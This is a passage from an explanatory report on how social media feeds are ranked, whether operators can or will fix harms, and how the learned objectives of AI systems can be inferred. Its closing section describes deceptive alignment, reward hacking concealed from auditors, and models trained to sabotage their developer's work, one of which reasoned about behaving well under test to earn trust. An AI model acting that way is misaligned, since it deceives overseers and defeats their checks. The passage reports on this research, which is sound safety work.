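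The emergency measures had side effects. The employee who guessed at their success also recorded "collateral damage" to posts that broke no rules, and resentment among Republican users who felt targeted. Facebook's software could not reliably detect whether very new groups were political, so the company stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old. This held back new "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that Donald Trump had been robbed of the election, but presumably also new groups unrelated to politics. Facebook kept that rule but dropped other limits on groups after an internal study found that they reduced growth too much for the harm they prevented.

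Facebook also had to decide when to end its emergency measures. Rosen (2021), its head of integrity, says in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that it turned some off as warning signs, such as spikes in reported posts, subsided, and kept many others on until the inauguration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that an internal spreadsheet lists as many as 22 measures that Facebook rolled back at some point after the election. Former employees told Mac and Frenkel that the company had also worried about complaints from users.

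Facebook had withdrawn several measures by early December and relied on reported posts to gauge the danger. Complaints about posts inciting violence did not soar until the morning of 6 January, when there was little time left to act. At emergency meetings later that day, managers approved further steps, including limits on how fast certain videos could spread, Fortune (2021) reports. Facebook then brought back several of the measures it had withdrawn.

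### Scoring posts for quality

Emergency measures are temporary, but an operator can build similar judgements into everyday ranking by giving each post a *quality score* that is the same for every viewer. The score may come from paid raters or from a model trained to imitate them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews the effects of such signals, drawing on published research, leaked documents and a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms.

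Many of those participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to have low quality scores, especially on politics and health. Weighting quality more heavily therefore costs some engagement at first. Two experiments suggest that the loss can reverse:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from ranking for a random group of users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
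| YouTube lowered "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |

A typical one- or two-week launch test would probably have favoured the wrong version in both cases. The operator can avoid this mistake by waiting longer, but must then accept lower figures for months based on a forecast.

These results don't show that every improvement in quality makes up for the engagement it loses. The scores that mattered most in Facebook's experiment were for clickbait and pages full of adverts, which annoy the people who click on them. Removing a false rumour that its readers enjoy might not bring anyone back.

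Quality scores can also be very effective when the operator accepts the downsides. Meta's software for spotting viral hoaxes, which the company switched off in 2025, could reduce their reach by more than 90%, according to company analyses cited by Platformer.

Labels for a post's subject carry a different risk, because people's interests change. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, give the example of new parents who keep getting posts about babies after losing interest. A system that reacts quickly enough to avoid this may overreact to a passing mood.

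### Asking people

An operator can also ask a random sample of users whether a particular post was worth their time, use a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add those predictions to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect. If both follow a bell curve, the tenth of posts with the best predictions would get actual answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 64% of all posts. The improvement is modest for one reader but could be large over billions of views. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

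Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Participants had found that asking users whether a post made them angry gave very different results from asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5, which may be why YouTube offered one "not good" option and four kinds of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Operators can exploit this sensitivity. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way adds legitimacy to the operator's judgement but is not an independent check on that judgement.

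Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions was associated with better retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Surveys about a person's whole experience are harder to use, because a single ranking change rarely affects the answers enough to measure. Mark Zuckerberg justified Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change partly by citing research on well-being. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people that year, it found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

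Narrower aims are easier to achieve. An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but did not change general well-being. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that making people happier in general was quite difficult.

### Rewarding agreement across divides

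*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose an audience is half left-wing and half right-wing. Post A is approved of by 90% of one side and 10% of the other, and Post B by 45% of each. Ranking by total approval puts Post A first, by 50% to 45%. A simple bridging rule could score each post by its approval on the less favourable side, putting Post B first by 45% to 10%.

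Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook study of comments from 2020, which found that those that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter used a similar principle to select Community Notes, which are users' corrections to misleading posts, and its researchers found that notes with more varied support scored higher for helpfulness.

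Facebook also tried using negative reactions from varied audiences to identify authors of low-quality posts. This raised a survey measure of quality by more than 2%.

Rewarding posts that people on both sides approve of is easier for comments and corrections than for a whole feed. A correction is supposed to persuade both sides, but much of what people enjoy, such as a joke about their own town, appeals to only one group. The operator must also choose which groups count as the two sides. If the rule considers only left and right, a post that insults a small religious minority could win approval from both. A minority's justified complaint about the majority might do badly under any version of the rule.

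### Ranking by values that people choose

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users set the ranking criterion themselves. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on 19 basic values, the same list Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores.

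Suppose a reader gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5. A post about neighbours repairing a flooded school scores 5 for caring and 0 for power, so its total is 5. A politician's boast about helping the same school scores 4 for each, so its total is 4 − 2 = 2. A friend's photo of her lunch might express neither value and score 0.

The researchers first checked whether people could tell that a feed followed a given value. They took about 270 posts at a time from each participant's For You feed on X and showed the participant the top 20 under two rankings, one by X and one by a value that mattered to the participant. The 141 participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

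A second experiment gave 250 people sliders for the weights. Those who changed one slider later identified their feed correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. Someone who recognised the feed in 23% of trials and guessed in the rest would also score 61.5%. People found the controls easy enough to use, but more detailed control made the result harder to check.

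The order of posts in the new feeds had little in common with X's order. Among participants who could set all 19 sliders, the rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.06, so they agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. This slightly overstates the result, because X had already selected every post in the experiment, and almost any unrelated criterion would give a correlation near zero.

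The experiments also did not test most of what an operator would need to know. Participants used an experimental site and said which feed matched their settings, not which they preferred. Nobody measured whether they would return to such a feed, or how people would write posts for it. The method favours posts that express values strongly, and all 19 values became more prominent on average, so a feed like this might show more moralising posts and fewer posts about everyday life.

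When a language model reorders a feed, the instructions it is given can matter as much as the user's wishes. Ghasemian and colleagues tested how three language models reordered YouTube's suggested videos, using viewing records from 97 Americans. When they told the models only to match each person's recent viewing, the top of the list covered a narrower range of political views. Two of the models also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before.

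When the researchers then told the models to broaden the range of topics and views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme content, all three promoted much less of that content. The lists matched people's later viewing less closely than under the first instruction, but still more closely than YouTube's own order did. Real viewers never saw these lists, so the test did not measure whether anyone would have watched the videos. Human judges agreed with only 62% of the labels that marked a video as conspiratorial or extreme, so an operator that demoted videos on labels like these would penalise many harmless ones.

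A publisher might prefer to set a target for the whole audience. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a way to do this without retraining the model:

new score = old probability × (target share of the category ÷ current share)

Suppose entertainment makes up 40% of what a news site's model recommends, and the editors want 20%. The system multiplies the probability of every entertainment article by 0.5 and of everything else by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, then rescales each reader's probabilities to add up to 1. A reader whose recommendations were 80% entertainment now gets 60%, while one who started at 20% gets about 9%. The first reader is closer to the editors' target but still far above it, and the second, who started at the target, is now well below it.

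On records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, the method changed individual lists only slightly. On a standard measure, it closed at most 10% of the gap between readers' top 10 articles and the editors' mix, while an older method closed 87%. Kruse and colleagues stress that their method is faster and does better when all readers' lists are counted together. Predictions of what people would click became slightly more accurate when the target was the editors' mix, but generally less accurate when every category had to appear equally often. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how far the editorial aim is from what readers already choose. This test was also offline, so the long-term effects are unknown.

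### Giving users the controls

Most platforms at the 2023 workshop said that only a few percent of people use any ranking control beyond the follow button, though one platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold through techniques such as placing them on every post. Default settings matter far more than optional controls, so a company that offers a choice still largely determines the outcome. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

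Feedback that users rarely give can still improve everyone's feed if a model learns from it. In 2022 Facebook used feedback such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts each user would dislike, and added these predictions to its ranking. Answers to the "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones, so most of the people who benefited had probably never clicked the "X".

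This also lets a group press the button to hurt someone else. Some platforms limit how much such signals count, or give users trust scores to detect coordinated attacks.

Turning ranking off is a more drastic choice. In the 2020 experiments, switching people to a roughly chronological feed reduced the time they spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%, and increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Arcamona and colleagues add that individual controls may not address harms to society. A user who hides a false rumour improves her own feed, but this helps the person the rumour is about only if the system also shows it to fewer people.

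Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) argue in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* that usability remains a major barrier, and they built a set of controls called Pilot to address it. Language models may help by letting people write requests in ordinary sentences. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a sentence can express conditions that sliders can't, such as showing posts about caring only when they concern politics. But some of the workshop's participants doubted that people who rarely press a button would write out a request.

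Users can also act together without special controls. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what others saw. Some campaigns ask people to like and share posts by authors whom the system is thought to suppress.

Fedorova and colleagues analyse when this works. In their model, a system with limited data learns the tastes of the majority and misses those of a small group, so it recommends popular items to everyone. If enough majority users interact with a niche item, the system learns to recommend it to the people who want it. Their effort must be strong enough to change what the system learns, but not so strong that the system mistakes them for members of the small group and makes their own recommendations worse.

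A simulation with records from the book site Goodreads supported the idea. The researchers altered the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, so that they also seemed interested in 10 little-known ones. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of users. An operator that profits from engagement would also gain from the campaigners' extra activity, so it might have little reason to fix the underlying fault even if the protest succeeded.

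## Are companies unable to steer their systems, or unwilling?

An operator that profits from engagement may leave a fault in its feed because fixing it would cost money, or because nobody at the company knows how to fix it. Critics of social media often conflate these explanations, although the first calls for giving the company a reason to fix the fault and the second calls for better tools or a simpler system.

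### Two kinds of alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ when the system has *externalities*, meaning effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

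In two of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it also increases political polarisation. One example is a failure of direct alignment. Mark gave the system too narrow a goal, did not expect it to affect people's politics, and is dismayed that it did. The other is a failure of social alignment, because he learns of the polarisation and does not change course.

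The software and its effects are the same in both examples, so an outsider who measured the polarisation exactly still could not tell which Mark had built the feed. She would need to know what he wanted and what he did once he learned of the polarisation.

### The case that operators get results they did not choose

According to Korinek and Balwit, an operator can fail to work out what it wants, fail to convey this to the system, or fail to get the system to act on it correctly. Facebook has had trouble with all three. In 2018 it wanted both happier users and more posts, and it was unclear which mattered more. It conveyed its aim through a points system that rewarded a long insult as much as a long compliment. In 2021, a bug made its software spread posts it was supposed to demote.

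The best evidence that companies are unable to steer their systems is that feeds sometimes harm the operator too. Facebook lost daily users in India because of its 2018 measure, and by early 2019 the measure no longer got people to open the app more often. Even a company that cared only about profit would not have chosen these results.

This explains why operators are surprised by their feeds, but not why a fault persists after staff have found it and tested a fix. From then on, the operator is choosing to leave the fault in place, even if it did not intend it.

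### The case that feeds do what operators want

The opposing view is that feeds work well for the companies that run them and badly for other people. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* (2022) judged that Twitter's recommender seemed directly aligned with the company's goals because it was very effective at keeping users engaged, and compared its effects on public debate to pollution. When a factory pollutes a river, its owner gets the goods and the neighbours get the dirty water. The owner still controls the plant and can't excuse the pollution by blaming the factory.

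Brookings also explains why a feed can stay harmful after its operator removes forbidden posts. The recommender can still spread any post that follows the rules, and the posts that come closest to breaking them often get the strongest reactions.

The companies' financial results give this view some support. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 to $200.97 billion, and YouTube's passed $60 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). A business that grows this fast is evidently getting much of what it wants. But the figures can't show whether a feed with fewer harmful posts would earn less.

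The Brookings verdict also depends on engagement being Twitter's goal. If Twitter wanted people to be glad they had visited and used engagement as a stand-in, then raising engagement would show only that the system met its specified objective, not that it was directly aligned.

The view that companies are unable to steer their systems is often compatible with the view that they are unwilling to. Facebook's 2018 system could harm Facebook by driving away users in India and harm the public by rewarding political attacks in Poland. The views conflict only over particular faults, when one side says the company could have fixed the problem and the other says it did not know how.

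### The case that competition leaves little choice

An operator might know how to improve its feed and want to, but fear losing users to a rival. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations with competing AI systems. When one improves its system, it takes market share from the other, so its workers, shareholders and suppliers all have an interest in its success.

Suppose two video apps compete for the same viewers, and each must decide whether to keep autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The table shows invented figures for one app's viewing time, in millions of hours a day.

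| | Rival keeps autoplay | Rival drops autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| This app keeps autoplay | 50 | 60 |
| This app drops autoplay | 35 | 45 |

The app gets 15 million more hours of viewing by keeping autoplay than by dropping it, whether or not its rival keeps it. If it dropped autoplay alone, its viewing time would fall 30%, from 50 million hours to 35 million. If a rule made both companies drop autoplay, each would lose only 10%.

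With these numbers, neither company would want such a rule, because both prefer 50 to 45. A company loses more by dropping autoplay if its competitor keeps it, but the two would keep it even if they could agree to drop it. Now suppose that lawsuits and lost goodwill reduce the value of keeping autoplay by the equivalent of 8 million hours for each company. Each then ends up with 42 if both keep it and 45 if both drop it, while a company that drops it alone still gets only 35. Both would therefore gain the equivalent of 3 million hours from a common rule, but either would lose 7 million by dropping autoplay alone.

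An operator in that position should want its rivals to face the same limits. Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states may be a sign of this. According to Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over 10 years, but $5.3 billion of this depends on TikTok and YouTube making similar agreements. Meta may have worried about being the only company under such limits, though it may also have just found a way to pay less.

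Competition is a poor explanation for companies refusing changes that would do little harm to their business. Facebook's changes in late 2017 reduced the time people spent on it but not its number of daily users, and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos eventually raised watch time. Competition is a more plausible explanation for refusing changes that would make people use an app much less.

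Court orders could provide a better test. A New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to introduce protections for teenagers in that state. Florida has no such order and rejected the August settlement. If the protections reduce teenagers' use of Instagram in New Mexico, and many of those teenagers move to TikTok while teenagers in Florida do not, Meta will have some evidence that it loses users when it acts alone.

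### What American juries have decided

Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, brought the first of many injury cases to reach a jury. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she argued that features such as autoplay, notifications and recommendation algorithms had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia, an obsessive worry about her appearance. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial.

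On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the designs were dangerous, failed to warn users and caused the plaintiff substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensation and, because it found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*).

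Meta replied that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

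The jury found that the companies knew of the danger, which suggests that they weren't simply surprised by it. The finding does not show that they could have made their recommendations safe, because a company can be at fault for failing to warn people about a danger it doesn't know how to remove. The verdict also covered the apps' whole design, not just ranking. Meta and YouTube can switch off autoplay or endless scrolling whenever they like, so they could never plausibly claim that they were unable to change those features.

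Some coverage went further than the findings that Duffy describes. The Free Press Journal wrote that the jury had treated the apps as defective products "engineered to exploit the developing brains of children". A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it intends no harm. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find something worse than negligence, but malice, oppression or fraud would each have been enough, so the award does not show what jurors thought the companies had intended.

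Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents. One reportedly said that to "win big with teens", Meta had to attract them as "tweens", before their teenage years. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew that some were below its age limit. The quoted passages do not record a decision to promote harmful posts or to reject a particular fix, and one side's lawyers selected them.

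Mark Zuckerberg's defence came closer to a claim of inability. The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* reports him saying that he had "always wished for faster progress" in identifying children under 13, but that Meta had eventually reached the right place. Progress can be slow because a problem is hard or because a company assigns few staff to it. Meta's budgets and staffing records would be better evidence of which reason applies than Zuckerberg's account of his wishes.

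New Mexico has won two cases against Meta. In March, a jury found that the company had misled users about young people's safety and set penalties of $375 million. After a second phase of that trial, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds*. The judge also required new safeguards, including age verification and time limits, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*.

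In the other case, the state alleged that Facebook had let harmful content spread when this helped its profits. In September a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company were misleading, including some about hate speech and misinformation. But it rejected claims that Meta had misled people about its fact-checking and its efforts to remove harmful content. The jury judged what Meta told the public, so its verdict does not establish that Meta put profit first when it ranked posts.

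A larger trial might have tested that claim more directly. More than two dozen states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to young people's mental health and putting profits before safety, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class (Law360, *'Profits Won'*). A settlement in August ended the trial before Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). A judge has approved the deal, but no jury decided whether the accusations were true.

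More evidence may emerge from the roughly 9,800 injury claims pending against the largest social media companies. Atkins (2026) reports in *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight* that a test case brought by school districts was still awaiting trial in federal court in mid-November.

### What the European Commission has found so far

Korinek and Balwit distinguish harms that result from operators breaking existing norms from harms that existing norms do not cover. American juries have mostly applied old duties, such as taking reasonable care and not misleading customers. The EU's Digital Services Act created new duties for large platforms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the law makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design'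 a Systemic Risk*). Under this approach, a regulator does not first have to prove that a company wanted those effects.

The Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings on these designs in 2026:

| Date | Service | Preliminary finding | Changes the Commission suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll and similar features could put users into "autopilot mode" | Redesign the app |
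| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalised recommendations may encourage compulsive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks, and make recommendations less engagement-driven |
| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | Users who watch videos about sadness or body image get more of them | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, and test the algorithm regularly |

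The July entry is based on Erkul Dayanç (2026), *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*. The November entry is based on the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* and the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case, and the companies can reply before it decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. So far it has fined only Temu, AliExpress and X under the Digital Services Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

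TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November it said that the Commission had misrepresented its platform's architecture and that users had "direct and intuitive control" over what they saw (Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). Meta also disputes the findings against it (TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

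The November findings are the most directly relevant to ranking. The Commission thinks TikTok failed both to assess the risk of "rabbit holes" and to reduce it, so both prediction and correction were poor. It also says TikTok gives more weight to how long people watch than to their explicit requests to see less of something. For example, a feed might add 1 point to a topic for each second of viewing and subtract 20 when the user presses "not interested". A girl who watches a dieting video for 45 seconds before pressing the button would still raise the topic's score by 25 points.

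TikTok could give viewing time a different weight, or stop using it, without understanding everything its model has learned. But people watch every video for at least a moment and rarely press a button, so without viewing time the feed might become much worse at finding videos they like. TikTok is well placed to measure this loss with an experiment.

In September, a Commission spokesperson also addressed companies' ability, saying that Meta offers certain safety measures for children in the United States and that TikTok does the same in China (Eunews, 2026). A company that already provides a measure in one country can hardly say it lacks the technology to provide it elsewhere. It could still say that the measure does little good or that local law requires it to work differently.

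In another EU case, Facebook and Instagram users needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content. Meta has promised to reduce this to two, and the Commission has made the promise binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta could presumably have shortened the form at any time, but it agreed to do so only after the Commission had found a possible breach. Making recommendations "less engagement-driven" is harder to define and check than a click limit, since an operator could stop using one signal and let another take its place.

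### How to tell inability from unwillingness

The evidence of unwillingness is strongest when the operator knew of a remedy that worked, knew roughly what it would lose by using it, and someone recorded a decision not to use it, but few cases meet all three conditions.

| Case | Known remedy | Known cost | Recorded decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's "bad for the world" test | Strong demotion | Fewer sessions | Launched a weaker version | Unwilling to pay the full cost |
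| Facebook's failed demotions, 2021–22 | None until engineers found the bug | Not relevant | Fixed the bug once found | Unable at the time |
| Viewing time on TikTok | Proposed by the Commission | Not established | None published | Unclear |

How much viewing time the operator would lose also matters. An operator that refuses to give up 0.1% of viewing time to prevent a serious harm is plainly putting its own interests first. If it would lose 20%, and much of that time would go to a rival with a worse feed, the refusal is easier to defend. The operator's forecasts would help to distinguish these cases if they included both the loss from acting alone and the loss under a rule that applied to every operator.

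Under this test, a company can appear unable to fix a harm because it chose not to study it. If managers reject a proposal to study the harm, staff may never discover a remedy. Rejected research proposals and disbanded research teams are therefore also evidence of unwillingness, though a company may cut research simply to save money.

Operators also control most of the records. Employees who expect a lawsuit may put less in writing, and lawyers can withhold some documents as privileged legal advice. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge who approved the states' settlement raised concerns about how Meta was handling this privilege. The lack of a recorded decision is therefore only weak evidence that nobody made one.

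Even with a complete record, people could disagree about what the operator should have done. Korinek and Balwit point out that society has clear preferences about some choices and none about others. Most people would probably want a feed to stop sending dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder. They would not agree on how much political news a feed should show, so an operator that declines to change the amount may be neither unable nor unwilling to serve the public.

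## How can anyone tell what objective a trained system has learned?

X publishes how much a predicted reply adds to a post's score, but nobody can look up a language model's learned objective, meaning what the finished model's behaviour tends towards. The model's operator first trains it to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then usually trains it further to give answers that people or other models score highly. Each stage has a specified objective, but training spreads its effects over billions of parameters, none of which records the learned objective. People have to infer that objective from what the model does, from activity inside the network, or from the reasoning the model writes out.

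### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

Behaviour depends on both a goal and a way of turning goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second part a *planner*, which includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only what the goal and the planner produce together. The paper is about inferring what people want, but its argument applies to any system whose competence is unknown.

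Suppose a man always takes the stairs when he could take the lift. At least three explanations fit:

| His goal | His planner |
|---|---|
| To get exercise | Picks the best action for his goal |
| To avoid exercise | Picks the worst action for his goal |
| None | Takes the stairs whatever his goal is |

Watching him in more buildings won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict that he will take the stairs every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, any goal can fit that behaviour if the person's way of turning goals into actions is odd enough.

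A preference for the simplest explanation would probably count against a realistic account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Reversing both takes little more than two minus signs, so the first two explanations are about equally simple. A realistic account is probably longer than all three, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument about the realistic account is informal, and the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language.

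People still judge each other's goals every day, often in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. Someone studying a language model can make such assumptions too, for example that a model that solves hard programming problems is probably not choosing the worst action for its goal.

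Other ambiguities are harder to remove. A model that praises a user's faulty business plan may tend to please people, or it may be honest but bad at judging plans. Training it to judge plans better would fix the second fault but not the first. An operator could try to tell which fault the model has by checking whether it still praises the plan when the user says she dislikes it. Such a test works only if the operator thinks of it and the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere.

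### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a video game called CoinRun to show how easily people can misjudge what objective a system has learned. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a program to play the game, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

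Once the program played well, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The program still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

This problem differs from choosing a bad proxy, as an operator does when it maximises replies. These researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the training levels did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". The imagined feed from earlier has the same fault if its model learns to favour quarrelsome authors. As long as those authors write only about politics, nobody can tell whether the model favours the authors or the arguments. Seeing how it ranks their holiday photos would show which.

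The program might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, so the researchers tested it on levels with a wall that the player could pass through. In all 114 cases, it passed through the wall and kept going right. But another part of the program, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts had learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin. It may therefore be misleading to speak of a system as having a single learned objective.

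The program went for the coin much more often when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to find them anywhere in new levels.

But the researchers had to know that position was the problem. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the researchers cared about colour or shape, which the training did not specify. The operator of a language model faces the same problem with far more features, and cannot list them all.

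A program can also learn to treat a step towards its goal as a goal in itself. In a third game, the reward came only from opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

### Could a model have an internal objective?

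*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests that training could produce a model that is itself an *optimiser*, with an internal objective that its operator never wrote. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for parameters that score well.

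Suppose researchers reward a program for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The program might learn to search for routes to doors, or for routes to anything red. Either would earn full reward until the program met a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the specified objective and the internal one the *inner alignment problem*. The *outer alignment problem* is the gap between what the operator intends and what it specifies, such as when a feed is set to maximise replies but its operator wants something else.

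They are most concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pursues the specified objective during training only because doing so serves its own objective. Good behaviour in training would then be no evidence of good behaviour later. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which looks at how a system adapts, would not detect deceptive alignment if the model adapted as the operator hoped during the test.

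Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge several weak points in their proposal. They write that the conditions under which training produces such models are very poorly understood, and that it is unclear whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. They compare training to evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They do not expect this analogy to survive close scrutiny.

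CoinRun is weaker evidence for the proposal than it may seem, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, and a program with only a learned habit of moving right would play the way the researchers observed. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate an internal optimiser. The difference matters to an operator because a habit may fail when circumstances change, whereas an optimiser would search for another way to reach the same result.

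Some newer evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately gave harmful goals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sabotage the company's own work. Two learned sabotage from coding tasks and also gave flawed answers to Anthropic employees' questions, although their sabotage training had not included such questions. One of these two wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal, and considered whether behaving well in a possible test would earn it more trust.

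A language model can therefore state a goal, reason about how to achieve it and apply it to unfamiliar tasks. But the researchers had trained this model on documents that described its sabotage and gave it a motive. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a goal, or that the model searched internally through plans in the sense Hubinger and colleagues mean.

### Audits for hidden objectives

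Researchers can't easily check whether they have correctly inferred an ordinary model's objective, because nobody knows the right answer. In an *auditing game*, one team gives a model a hidden objective and others try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. Their model's objective was *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the scores used for training, and they trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

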